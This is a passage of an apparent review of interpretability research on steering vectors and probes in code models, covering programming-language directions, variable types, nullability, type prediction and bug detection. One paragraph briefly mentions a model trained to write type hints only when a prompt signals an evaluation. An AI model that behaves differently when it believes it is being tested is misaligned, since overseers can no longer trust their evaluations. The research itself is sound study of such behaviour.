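At a given layer, the vector towards CuPy is the negative of the vector towards NumPy. A badly estimated direction should therefore weaken steering both ways, unless the best layer differs between the two targets. So the asymmetry in steering probably has more to do with the model's starting point or with what the later layers can do after the vector is added. Rahman and colleagues report the pattern but don't test its cause.

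A steering vector can look much more effective for a common target than for a rare one, even when its effect on the log-odds is identical. Suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds of its target. If the model chooses the target 30% of the time without steering, the share rises to about 90%. If it starts at 1%, the same vector raises it only to about 17%. A model that already writes Python in 95% of cases will score highly for Python even if the vector has no effect. Comparing changes in log-odds would remove this distortion, although the estimates would be imprecise for options that almost never occur.

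A lack of training examples could also limit steering towards Boost. The vector may move the activations towards Boost, but the model still has to produce correct Boost function names, and it may revert to the standard library when it can't. Models tend to use PyTorch over TensorFlow, yet steering imposed TensorFlow even on prompts that specified PyTorch. This suggests that the target library doesn't have to be the default as long as it is common, but the evidence comes from only one pair of libraries.

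Some of the asymmetry may come from the scoring, because Qwen3-32B, the language model that judged the outputs, had to assign each program to one library in the pair. Seaborn is built on Matplotlib, and Seaborn scripts often import both. Programs that use Boost generally use STL too, and CuPy copies most of NumPy's interface. A mixed program would be hard to classify, and the three targets that did worst against opposing prompts are the most likely to produce mixed programs. Checking which library each program calls would show how much this affected the scores.

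### How little is needed to switch languages

Sharma and Raman changed the programming language with a much smaller intervention. They looked for a single neuron, a unit inside a multilayer perceptron. A neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity, so increasing its activity steers the model along that vector.

To find a neuron for C++, one study used the model's output matrix to convert each neuron's weights into token probabilities. It then divided the probability of the token "CPP" by the average probability of the neuron's 100 most probable tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neuron with the highest ratio was in layer 27, the last layer, counting from 0.

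Before the intervention, C++ did not exceed 10% of the outputs on any problem. When the neuron's activity was artificially increased, C++ dominated the outputs on almost all problems, often coming close to 100%, and Julia disappeared.

This is a large effect, but it does not require a general representation of C++. Chat models usually put a language label at the start of a code block, and a neuron in the last layer could make the model choose C++ by raising the score of the C++ label. Once the label and a few lines of C++ are in the context, ordinary next-token prediction will continue in C++, so the steering would only need to change one early token. Sharma and Raman did not establish that their neuron works this way, but they found the method brittle, with limited success across prompt styles and model sizes.

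Their second method also chooses which vector to add. For each prompt, they compute the difference between activations on a C++ answer and on a baseline answer. They group these differences into clusters and train a linear probe at each layer to select the cluster average to add. Further training refines the probes during generation. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised average probe accuracy by 15% over an earlier version of the method, and accuracy in layers 0 to 6 by 61.5%. These figures measure how well the probes select a cluster, not how much the share of C++ programs increased.

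The early-token explanation also applies to Rahman and colleagues' neutral prompts, which contain no code to counteract the steering vector. A harder test is to give the model a program in one language and steer it towards another.

### Whether the steered programs work

A study in *Science* by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others, which MIT News reported on in 2026, came close to this test. The team asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to restate a Python program and added vectors for JavaScript. They obtained the vectors by comparing requests to translate a program with requests to reproduce it in its original language. This contrast targets the output language much more directly than comparing Python and C++ prompts, because the source program can stay the same.

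They compared five ways of finding the vectors and used GPT-4o to rate the translations from 1 to 5. Linear and logistic regression beat the difference in means, while principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, produced no valid translations. The best method trained a non-linear predictor of the concept and used the direction along which its predictions changed most. Weak results from a difference in means are therefore poor evidence that no effective direction exists.

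The team also ran 15 programs selected at random from those with the highest rating. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other passed after an extra curly brace was removed. This shows that steering can change a program's language while preserving what the program does. The sample excluded lower-rated programs, so it does not give an overall success rate. The method adds a vector at most or all layers, so the results do not show that one vector at one layer would be enough.

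Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran unit tests on every program. All their prompts end with the same instructions, and the researchers edited the information the model had stored at those final tokens. In an attention layer, each token has a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens use to find and retrieve information from it. The researchers computed differences in means for the keys and values across layers and tokens, and added them after the model had processed the prompt. They also blocked the model's access to the words that specified the original language, so it had to rely on the edited information.

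The experiments changed a program's language using edits derived from prompts for other functions. For example, prompts about multiplying a number's digits could help produce the Java-to-Rust edit for a function that adds them. The experiments covered four simple functions on digits and ten languages, and counted a program as successful only if it was in the intended language and passed all six unit tests. In two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, edits from other functions generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the same function. They also worked when combined with edits that changed the function.

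Christensen and colleagues never applied the edits to Python prompts, because Python was the default of every model they tested and including it would have inflated the scores. The edits had no comparable effect in Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code, but a model that writes the programs poorly would fail this test regardless of its representations. The prompts used to compute the edits had exactly the same wording as the prompts that received them, which the researchers think contributed to the high success rate. The result supports an additive representation of language that carries over between functions. It is weaker evidence for a single direction, because each edit consists of many vectors at different layers and tokens.

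### Neurons that languages share

The evidence on necessity comes from groups of neurons, which Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, switched off in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to 50,000 files or articles for each of 11 programming languages and English, and recorded how often each neuron was active on each language. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives a distribution p′ over the 12 languages, whose entropy is

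−Σ p′(z) log p′(z), summed over the languages z

A neuron's entropy ranges from 0, if it is active on only one language, to log 12 (about 2.48), if it is equally active on all 12. Kargaran and colleagues selected low-entropy neurons for each language, about 400 in the main comparison, and set their activity to zero. They then measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises when the model predicts text less well.

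In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons generally damaged predictions for that language more than for others, though the gap was much smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama 7B, the changes were small throughout, and only English was clearly affected more than the other languages when its neurons were switched off. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes damaged predictions for other languages more than for the target language. The researchers suggest that CodeLlama's long additional training on code led its programming languages to share more neurons, but they did not test this.

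The selected neurons were most common in the first few layers, with a smaller peak around layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mostly in the last three of the 32 layers, where the model prepares its next token. This fits the possibility that a single late neuron can switch the output language without controlling how the model represents the program in earlier layers.

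Kargaran and colleagues had the models translate programs between seven languages and applied the output matrix to activations at intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, its intermediate layers produced words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language but occur in other programming languages or English. Across all translations, English keywords had the highest probabilities in the second half of the layers. Among the programming languages, the output language ranked first, followed by C++ and C#, and the input language had less influence.

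C++ and C# may rank high partly because they have some of the largest keyword sets, which gives an intermediate token more chances to match. The result for the output language also doesn't separate a plan to write in that language from the effect of code already in the context. The researchers supplied the correct translation one token at a time, so by the middle of a program the context already contained plenty of code in the output language.

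The models also gave similar activations to equivalent programs. In the second-to-last layer, a program and its translation were more similar to each other than to any non-matching program about 90% of the time, on average. But the matching programs in Kargaran and colleagues' data also shared variable names and usually comments, which may explain some of the similarity. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* by Utpala, Gu and Chen (2024), among the evidence that code models represent meaning across languages.

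If equivalent programs in different languages have much of their activation in common, subtracting the averages can cancel the shared part and leave a vector for the language. That would explain why the difference in means works even though the languages share neurons. The two findings are compatible because a direction in the residual stream can combine contributions from many neurons, including some that are also active on other languages.

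### Language identity on the five tests

The evidence is strongest for sufficiency. The other tests have given more limited results, and in several cases researchers could easily run the decisive experiment with vectors they already have.

| Test | Result for programming language | Experiment that would settle more |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Easy for the context language; unclear for the output language | Use the projection of a neutral prompt onto the vector to predict the language the model then writes |
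| **Sufficient** | Well supported, especially for common languages and libraries | Compare the vector with random vectors of the same length |
| **Necessary** | Partial evidence from groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, weak in CodeLlama 7B | Ablate the direction between Python and C++ when the prompt requests C++ |
| **Selective** | Partial evidence from steered programs that pass unit tests | Measure correctness and the probability of other languages at each steering strength |
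| **General** | Supported across simple functions and several models, less so for rare targets | Test the same vectors on long files and real user requests |

The readability experiment would be particularly useful because a neutral prompt contains no code. If the projection before the first output token predicted whether the model would write Python or C++, the direction would be measuring something about the coming output. Otherwise, the vector could still steer the model by changing the first few tokens, but there would be little reason to say it represents the model's choice.

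Adding types does not make a Python-to-C++ vector unselective, because switching from untyped Python to C++ requires them, as does switching to Go. If the vector also made Java more likely, it might represent a move away from Python, or towards languages with syntax similar to C++, rather than towards C++ in particular. Rahman and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because its judge could only choose between the two languages in the pair.

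Even a vector that passed all five tests would represent only a contrast between two languages. The average activations for ten languages can differ along as many as nine independent directions, so no single direction can separate every language from all the others as one direction can separate Python from C++. The linear representation hypothesis can still hold for programming language, but it would have to describe a set of directions, and the size of that set would depend on how many languages the model distinguishes.

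## Types, type annotations and nullable values

A model that writes code can deal with types in at least four senses, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

The **variable type** is the kind of value a variable holds. In `read_age`, `text` holds a string with or without the annotation `str`. **Type prediction** is the task of filling in a missing annotation, such as the `str` in `text: str`. The **annotation habit** is a model's tendency to write annotations where the language makes them optional. The **typing discipline** is a language's rule about types. Go requires parameter types, while Python makes them optional.

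A model may represent `text` as a string and still write code without annotations, perhaps because the rest of the file has none. Another model may annotate everything but get the types wrong.

Variable types need a set of directions, as ten programming languages did. The habit of annotating types has two opposite poles, so it could lie along a single direction. Type prediction has many possible answers, so a direction could make a model perform it more reliably but could not supply the correct type.

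### Reading the type of a variable

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) trained linear probes to read variable types from two code models, SantaCoder-1.1B and CodeLlama-7B. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python. The underlying programs were the same, but names and literal values varied randomly between forms, so a probe could not succeed in one form by matching names from another.

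Each program defines two functions that accept different types, and then calls one of them with part of its name missing. Here is a small program of this kind without annotations, where the question mark stands for the gap:

```python
def f_a(s):
    return s.upper()

def f_b(k):
    return k * 0.5

n = 412
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_b` fits, because `n` is an integer and integers have no `upper` method. The result, `y`, is a floating-point number.

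The probes read the activation at the token where the model is about to fill the gap. One probe predicted the missing function, another predicted the type of the argument `n`, and a third predicted the type of the result `y`. The two type probes had eight possible outputs: strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each.

Gorgone and Carcassi report each probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe with random labels. They call this difference selectivity, which is unrelated to whether a direction is selective in the sense of the five tests. The control probes scored about chance, which is 12.5% for eight types, so a perfect type probe would have a selectivity of about 87.5 percentage points.

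| Trained on | Tested on | Argument type, SantaCoder | Argument type, CodeLlama | Result type, SantaCoder | Result type, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Java | 87 | 87 | 83 | 91 |
| Untyped Python | Untyped Python | 85 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Untyped Python | Java | 73 | 47 | 53 | 45 |
| Java | Untyped Python | 64 | 73 | 15 | 4 |

The score of 91 is higher than the stated maximum, so either that control probe fell below chance or the figure contains an error.

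Probes identified the argument's type with about 97% accuracy in both models, even without annotations. The directions also carried over between languages to a considerable extent. A probe trained only on untyped Python could read types in Java, so its directions at least partly match those in code that declares its types. This is good evidence that the models represent some variable types in a form that Java and Python share.

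How much inference this involves is less clear. In the example above, the line `n = 412` reveals the type, because 412 looks like an integer in either language. Some of the programs contain loops and conditionals, but the scores don't separate them from the simple ones. Lists are somewhat harder, since their syntax differs between Python and Java.

The result type is a better test of inference, but only in untyped Python. Java and annotated Python declare the type of `y` immediately before the gap, so a probe can score highly by detecting the declared type. Without that declaration, the probes were right about 53% of the time in SantaCoder and 57% in CodeLlama. Both figures are far above 12.5%, but the program contains only two candidate functions. A probe that detected both return types and chose between them at random would be right at least half the time, without any information about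 which function fitted the argument.

The function probe supports the same conclusion. In Java, it was right about 97% of the time in SantaCoder and almost always in CodeLlama. In untyped Python, where guessing would give 50%, it was right 54% and 62% of the time. The Python activations therefore contain the argument's type but little information about which function accepts it, at least at this token and to a linear probe.

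Gorgone and Carcassi then gave the variables and functions misleading names, such as `var_int` for a string. On untyped Python, the argument score fell from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama. Transfer declined more in CodeLlama, where the score of a probe trained on Java dropped from 73 to 39 on untyped Python. Typical errors were mistaking integers for floating-point numbers, or one kind of list for another, while strings remained comparatively easy to recognise.

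Part of what looks like a direction for a type may therefore be a direction for variable names that usually go with that type. The part that remains when the names suggest the wrong type is better evidence of a direction for the type itself. It was clearest around the middle layers of both models. In later layers, scores fell noticeably when the names were misleading.

The choice of token also matters. In their first analysis of CodeLlama, Gorgone and Carcassi accidentally split the marker for the gap into four tokens, and correcting this improved the probes' accuracy. They acknowledge that the probes cannot show whether the models use these directions when they write code.

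A steering experiment could test that directly. In the example, the researcher would take the average activation for strings minus the average for integers and add it at the gap. If the model uses this direction, it should switch from `f_b` to `f_a`. The experiment would be harder with several variables in scope, because the model must also track which type belongs to which variable.

### Nullable values

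With the try block added, `read_age` returns either an integer or `None`. A value that may be `None`, or the equivalent in another language, is **nullable**. Nullability is useful to study because it occurs in almost every language and forgetting about it causes bugs. For example, adding 1 to `None` stops a Python program with an exception.

*How Language Models Understand Nullability* (Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern, 2025) tests whether models can follow nullable values. The researchers wrote 15 small programs for Pythia models to complete, and compared models of different sizes and at different points in training.

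A function that uses `read_age` illustrates the difficulty:

```python
def next_age(text):
    age = read_age(text)
    if age is None:
        return None
    return age + 1
```

Before the check, nothing in `next_age` shows that `age` might be `None`. A model that writes the check for the right reason has to get this information from the body of `read_age`. If `next_age` itself set `age` to `None` in one branch, all the evidence would be inside `next_age`.

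Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern found that models learn the local cases first. At that stage, their completions meet many of a Python type checker's requirements, but the models still fail to track nullable values through the whole program. With 15 programs, each accounts for almost 7 percentage points of a model's score, so the order in which the abilities appear is more informative than any single score.

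They also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a variable is nullable where the program reads it. Nullability can change within a function. On the line `if age is None`, for example, `age` may be `None`, but by the last line it can't be, because the function would already have returned. A direction for nullability must therefore reflect where the variable is read as well as its name.

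The internal representation became clearer as models grew and trained for longer, and their completions also improved. But larger and better-trained models improve at many things, so this doesn't show that the representation produces the better code. A more direct test would be to take a version of `read_age` that always returns an integer and push the activation at `age` towards "nullable". If the model then wrote an unnecessary check for `None`, that would show that pushing along this direction is enough to cause the check in that setting.

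### Correcting type predictions

The main steering experiments concern type prediction in Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations. Lucchetti and Guha published them in November 2025, in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They studied five models: StarCoderBase 1B and 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. An earlier version of the paper covers only the two StarCoderBase models but gives more detailed numbers.

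The experiments start from real programs that pass a type checker. The researchers remove one type annotation and ask the model to fill it in. Models with fill-in-the-middle training can do this directly. The researchers ask chat models to replace a placeholder, and they prefill the answer with the code up to the gap. In both cases, the model should write the type next.

From the tasks that a model solves, the researchers make harder ones with four kinds of edit:

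- renaming a parameter of a function;
- deleting an annotation other than the target;
- renaming a class or another type that the program defines;
- giving a built-in type a new name.

None of these edits changes what the program does or which type is correct. The researchers apply them one at a time, at random, until the model gives a wrong answer. In one 70-line Python program, the parameter `config` had the type `dict`. Renaming the parameter to `__tmp0` was enough to make a model predict `Repository` instead.

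This yields pairs of prompts with the same correct type, one that the model answered correctly and one that it did not. At each layer, the steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations of the original and edited prompts at the last token before the type.

The researchers built each vector from hundreds of pairs. They limited how often each type could appear because programs use `str` and `int` far more often than most other types. In the earlier version, the limit was 25 examples per target type. The published test sets contain 100 tasks for each model, and no type occurs more than four times.

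The models are good at predicting types, but the editing procedure deliberately collects their failures as test tasks, so accuracy before steering is 0 by construction. Steering can therefore only raise the score, and any disturbance that changes a model's answer has some chance of producing the right one. In the earlier version, random vectors corrected between 4% and 31% of the failures, depending on the model, language and edits, so 0 is the wrong baseline for judging a steering vector.

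The computed vectors did much better than that overall. When the test tasks could involve any of the edits, steering corrected 50–60% of the TypeScript failures, depending on the model. For tasks that involved only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. With 100 test tasks, the margin of error at these levels is about 10 percentage points, so the results establish a large effect but not a ranking of the five models.

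The earlier version shows how much depends on the edit. These are its results for StarCoderBase-7B:

| Edits | Python, computed vector | Python, random vector | TypeScript, computed vector | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 84% | 7% | 69% | 7% |
| Remove annotations | 49% | 11% | 39% | 18% |
| Rename variables | 20% | 11% | 26% | 9% |
| All edits | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4% |

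In the smaller StarCoderBase-1B, the computed vector corrected 29% of the TypeScript failures with renamed variables, only slightly more than the random vector's 26%.

Renaming variables may be harder to compensate for because their names are evidence about types. Replacing `config` with `__tmp0`, for example, removes a hint that the variable is a dictionary. A vector that is the same for every program cannot restore that hint and can only change how the model uses the remaining evidence. Renaming a class consistently, by contrast, removes a familiar word but leaves the relationships between the parts of the program intact.

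The scoring also explains some of the variation. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the original annotation, although other types may also pass the type checker, such as TypeScript's `any`, which accepts every value. Across the 70 combinations of model, language and edits, Lucchetti and Guha found a correlation of −0.69 between the success of steering and the share of wrong predictions that had passed the type checker. Steering worked better when the model had made a real type error than when it had written something acceptable but vague, such as `dict` where the programmer had written the more specific `Config`.

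#### Layers, languages and other ways to help the model

Steering worked best in the later middle layers of every model, and adding vectors at five adjacent layers worked better than at one or three. According to the earlier version, however, a single layer did nearly as well in StarCoderBase-1B on the tasks with renamed types. Using five layers helped more on harder edits, such as removing annotations. The main results therefore depend on five vectors, one for each layer, rather than on a single direction shared by all layers.

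The researchers also used vectors computed from one language in the other, and conclude that these worked nearly as well as vectors from the same language. The StarCoderBase-1B results in the earlier version support this more strongly for some edits than for others.

| Edits | Vector from Python, tested on Python | Vector from TypeScript, tested on Python | Vector from TypeScript, tested on TypeScript | Vector from Python, tested on TypeScript |
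|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 85% | 75% | 77% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 38% | 41% | 36% |
| All edits | 36% | 27% | 51% | 34% |

With renamed types, changing the language of the vector made little difference. With all edits, it reduced the number of corrections by between a quarter and a third. Random vectors corrected 16% of these Python tasks and 11% of the TypeScript ones, and the advantage over a random vector fell by almost half in both languages. Part of the vector's effect is common to Python and TypeScript, and part seems to be specific to each. The two are also a favourable pair for this test, since both place the type after a colon and make it optional.

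Lucchetti and Guha also tried putting two solved tasks of the same difficult kind in the prompt, which almost always helped less than steering. In AxBench, by contrast, prompting beat steering. Lucchetti and Guha's comparison was uneven, however, because the steering vector drew on hundreds of pairs and the prompt on only two examples. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came closer to matching steering. In the earlier version of the paper, StarCoderBase-1B fine-tuned for one pass through the training data was about as accurate as the steered model on Python tasks with renamed types.

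### What the steering vector represents

The steering vectors do not represent specific types. The same vector restores `dict` in one program, `float` in another and a class that exists only in a third. If it encoded `dict`, adding it would push every answer towards `dict`. No type occurs more than four times among the 100 test tasks, so a vector that always produced the same type could correct at most 4% of them, whereas the actual vectors corrected more than half. Lucchetti and Guha drew the same conclusion in the earlier version.

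The way they computed the vector leads to the same result. Suppose that the activation before the gap includes a vector τ(T) for the type T that the model is about to write. If T is the right type for a pair and T′ is the model's wrong answer to the edited prompt, then

v = mean of [τ(T) − τ(T′)] + mean of all other differences

No correct type dominates the pairs, so the average of τ(T) doesn't point strongly towards any one correct type. A single wrong answer could dominate, however, so v could include a push away from a common one such as `any`. There is little evidence of this, since steering was least effective when the model had chosen a vague type, so most of the effect seems to come from the other differences.

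The model has to get the correct type from the program itself. After steering, it can still work out that one parameter is a `dict` and another a `float`, so the edit did not destroy the information it needed. Lucchetti and Guha's interpretation is that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types that fails to activate on unusual code, and that the vector activates it. For the linear representation hypothesis, this is evidence for a direction that engages type prediction, but the types themselves could be represented in many different ways.

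The vector may instead represent the difference between familiar code and code with strange names like `__tmp0`. Every correct prompt in the pairs is an original file and every incorrect one is an edited file, and the researchers note that most of the models were trained on the original files. If the vector does represent this difference, adding it would counteract the effect of the strange names, and better type predictions would be one of several results.

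Lucchetti and Guha's procedure could produce the data to separate these explanations. They edit each program until the model fails, so many programs must pass through edited versions that the model still answers correctly. Subtracting the edited failures from these edited successes would give a new vector with much of the difference in familiarity removed. If it worked as well as the original, the case for a direction specific to type prediction would be much stronger. Testing the original vector on another task would also help. If it is a direction for familiar code, it should also improve the prediction of, for example, a missing function name after the same edits.

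### The habit of writing annotations

None of these experiments changes whether a model annotates its code at all. The closest evidence comes from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which instead looks for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

The researchers derived the direction from 300 artificial conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player discovers the criterion, the researchers compared the activations before and after the point where the text satisfies it. The "value" direction is the difference between the two means. It has no obvious connection with Python's type annotations (also called type hints).

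The task in the coding example is to decide whether one string can be turned into another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Without steering, Qwen3-8B wrote a function with annotations and no comments. When steered towards high value, it wrote essentially the same algorithm without the annotations. When steered towards low value, it kept the annotations and added a long comment explaining the approach.

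All three programs are wrong. Given "ba" and "ab", each returns `False`, although sorting "ba" gives "ab". The annotations disappeared but the algorithm did not improve, so their absence is evidence only of how the model presented its answer, not of the answer's quality.

A single example in which steering removes annotations and leaves the algorithm nearly unchanged doesn't show how often this happens, or that the steering was responsible, since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated ten solutions to each of 225 short programming exercises from LeetCode at several steering strengths. On average, steering towards high value reduced the use of type hints, the number of comments and the lines of code.

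The direction can therefore weaken the annotation habit in this model, but it is not selective. Jiang and colleagues give the simplest interpretation, which is that the model justifies itself less when it is more confident, and annotations are one form of justification. Shorter programs may also have fewer functions to annotate. Measuring the share of parameters with annotations would separate a change in the habit from a change in program length.

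Two further results make it unlikely that the value direction is mainly about annotations. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", when choosing from a list. When they asked 20 of these models to use the preferred word in names in their programs, the models wrote fewer type hints, comments and lines. Other words had no such effect, and in 11 models trained to avoid a word, the avoided word had the opposite effect. A preference unrelated to types can evidently change how a model annotates its code.

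They also examined a larger model that Hua and colleagues had trained to write type hints only when the prompt indicates an evaluation. They derived the value direction again from the same kind of game, and its readings were higher on the evaluation prompts. Higher value therefore goes with more annotations in this model, but pushing towards higher value produces fewer in another, which should not happen if the direction represented the annotation habit.

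A direction dedicated to type annotations would be simple to look for. A researcher could collect prompts that ask for the same Python functions with and without annotations, take the difference in mean activations, and add it to the model's activations on neutral prompts. A parser could count the annotated parameters, and a type checker could test whether the annotations are consistent with the code. Together, these measurements would distinguish a model that annotates more often from one that predicts types better.

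### How far each notion passes the tests

Nullability gets its own row below because, although it is part of a variable's type, the evidence for it comes from separate experiments.

| Notion | Readable | Sufficient | Necessary | Selective | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Variable type** | Yes, for eight simple types | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; misleading names affect the reading | Partly, between Java and Python |
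| **Nullable value** | Yes, with a probe | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Local cases come before whole programs |
| **Type prediction** | Not shown | Yes, for many failures after edits | Not shown | Not shown; tests contain no correct predictions to spoil | Partly, between Python and TypeScript |
| **Annotation habit** | Not shown | Yes, for removing annotations in one model | Not shown | No; comments and length change too | Across 225 short problems |
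| **Typing discipline** | Only as part of the language | Only as part of the language | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Probing and steering experiments have mostly studied different things. Probes can identify variable types, but none of these studies used the probes' directions to change a program. Steering can restore type predictions and remove annotations, but the vectors it uses do not encode types. Together, these results do not show that a model has a steerable direction for types.

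Lucchetti and Guha's original prompts would also be a good way to test whether the models need the steering direction to predict types in ordinary code. The model answers all of these prompts correctly by construction, so any loss of accuracy after ablating the direction would be easy to see. A much larger loss than from ablating random directions would show that the models need it. Otherwise, it would seem more likely that the vector corrects for unusual names than that it is part of how the models normally predict types.

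## Detecting errors, writing correct code and handling failure

At least three abilities of a code model involve errors. **Fault detection** is recognising that a program is faulty. **Correct generation** is writing a program that does what the task requires. **Failure handling** is writing code that deals with problems that arise while the program runs, for example by catching an exception, checking a returned error as Go programs do, or rejecting a bad input.

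Correctness and failure handling are separate properties of a program. The first version of `read_age` has no try block, but it is correct if every caller passes it digits. A version that catches `ValueError` and otherwise returns `int(text) + 1` handles failure but returns the wrong age for every valid input. Evidence that a model represents one of these properties as a direction is therefore not evidence that it represents the others that way. Checking a nullable value counts as failure handling, but the probe in the previous section detected whether a variable could be `None`, not whether the program handled that case.

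### Detecting faults in a given program

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on faulty code. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, in which a variable name was misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. Similar bugs in C and Scheme also activated it, as did division by zero and invalid arguments in function calls, but typos in English prose did not.

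The texts that activated the feature most strongly include a function named `thisFunctionCrashes` and a call to a method named `hahahaICrash`, where the programmer evidently caused the failure on purpose. Another example requests a page from a web address containing "wrong.host" and then catches the resulting exception, so the program may be correct. The feature may therefore track code that is about to fail, whether or not anyone made a mistake. It can also be active next to an exception handler without representing the handler.

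Templeton and colleagues then held the feature's activity at extreme values. With a large positive value, the model produced an error message for a correct program. With a large negative value, it predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. When they also added the Python interpreter's prompt for a new line to the input, the model rewrote the code without the bug, although this depended on the details of the input.

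These individual examples show that the feature can influence how the model treats a program, and in one case can lead it to repair a bug, but the model didn't add code to handle a failure in any of them. They don't measure how often the interventions succeed, or test whether the feature is necessary. A feature's activity never naturally falls below zero, so setting it to a large negative value does more than remove the feature. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of code error.

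#### Bugs in Java functions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features could identify bugs on a larger scale. It used 740 pairs of Java functions, each a buggy version and its fix. Of these, 488 came from Defects4J and 90 from GitBug-Java, two collections of bugs from open-source projects. The other 162 had artificial bugs and came from a Java version of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

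They ran the functions through GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B and extracted features with existing sparse autoencoders. They then trained random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, on the features that differed most between buggy and fixed versions. For comparison, they trained simpler classifiers on token frequencies and fine-tuned three other language models for the task.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of functions flagged as buggy that really are, with recall R, the share of buggy functions that the classifier flags:

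F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemma's features had F1 scores of 0.89 on GitBug-Java and 0.67 on HumanEval, and GPT-2's scored 0.76 on Defects4J. All three scores beat the fine-tuned models. But half of the functions are buggy, so a classifier that flagged every function would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, the same as the HumanEval result. The GitBug-Java score is much higher, but it comes from a test set of about 36 functions.

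The way Melo and colleagues selected features also limits what the scores reveal about directions. They ranked each feature j by

Δⱼ = mean of |fⱼ(buggy) − fⱼ(fixed)|

Because the ranking uses an absolute value, a feature that rises for half of the bugs and falls for the other half can rank as high as one that always rises, though only the second would consistently indicate buggy code. The random forest can also combine features non-linearly, so high accuracy would show that the activations contain information about bugs, but not that a single direction represents it.

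The information may also be superficial. In one pair, the buggy function adds a slash to a database address even when no database name follows. The feature that Melo and colleagues highlight is active where the code joins strings, which the fixed version also does. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can produce seemingly interpretable features even for models with random weights.

#### A direction for correctness

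Two related studies tested single directions. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a task together with either a correct program or one that failed its tests. They computed the differences between the models' activations on correct and incorrect programs, found the direction in which those differences varied most, and used it to choose the correct program from four candidates.

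When the direction came from the same benchmark as the test, it gave the correct choice in 41–61% of tasks, compared with 25% for guessing. It also did better than the models' stated confidence and the probabilities they assigned to the programs. The models were reading finished programs, so this is evidence about fault detection, not about their ability to write correct code.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such a direction generalises. A correct program and a failed attempt usually differ in algorithm, variable names and style as well as correctness. To isolate correctness, the researchers made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement, and kept the edited programs that failed their tests.

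A difference in means from these pairs worked well on new pairs of the same kind but not on independently written programs. These are the results for BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks require external libraries:

| Source of the direction | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and single-fault edits | Separate new programs from their edits | 83.3% |
| Programs and single-fault edits | Choose the correct program from four | 19.6% |
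| Programs and independent failed attempts | Choose the correct program from four | 56.7% |

Choosing from four programs is harder than telling a program from its edited copy, but 19.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of layer was part of the problem, since selecting the layer on the four-way task raised the accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. On HumanEval, the direction from single-fault edits did almost as well as the one from independent attempts (47.6% against 52.8%).

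The direction may score low on BigCodeBench because it partly measures how unusual the code looks. A mechanical edit can make a program look odd, whereas the incorrect candidates came from capable language models and probably looked natural. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues found that choosing the most probable candidate identified the correct program in only 5–6% of BigCodeBench tasks, so the wrong programs were usually more predictable. A direction for unusual code would therefore separate originals from their edits but rank the wrong candidates above the correct ones. This is a conjecture, but Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that the two tasks do not measure the same property.

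### Writing correct programs

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied programs that a model wrote itself. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description and three tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all three. The model solved 29.9% of the problems.

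The researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A feature there can at most indicate whether the model is likely to succeed, and can't detect a fault in the program. The researchers used one set of features to predict the outcome and another to steer it.

#### Predicting success and failure

The feature that predicted incorrect programs had an F1 score of 0.821, and the one that predicted correct programs had 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code.

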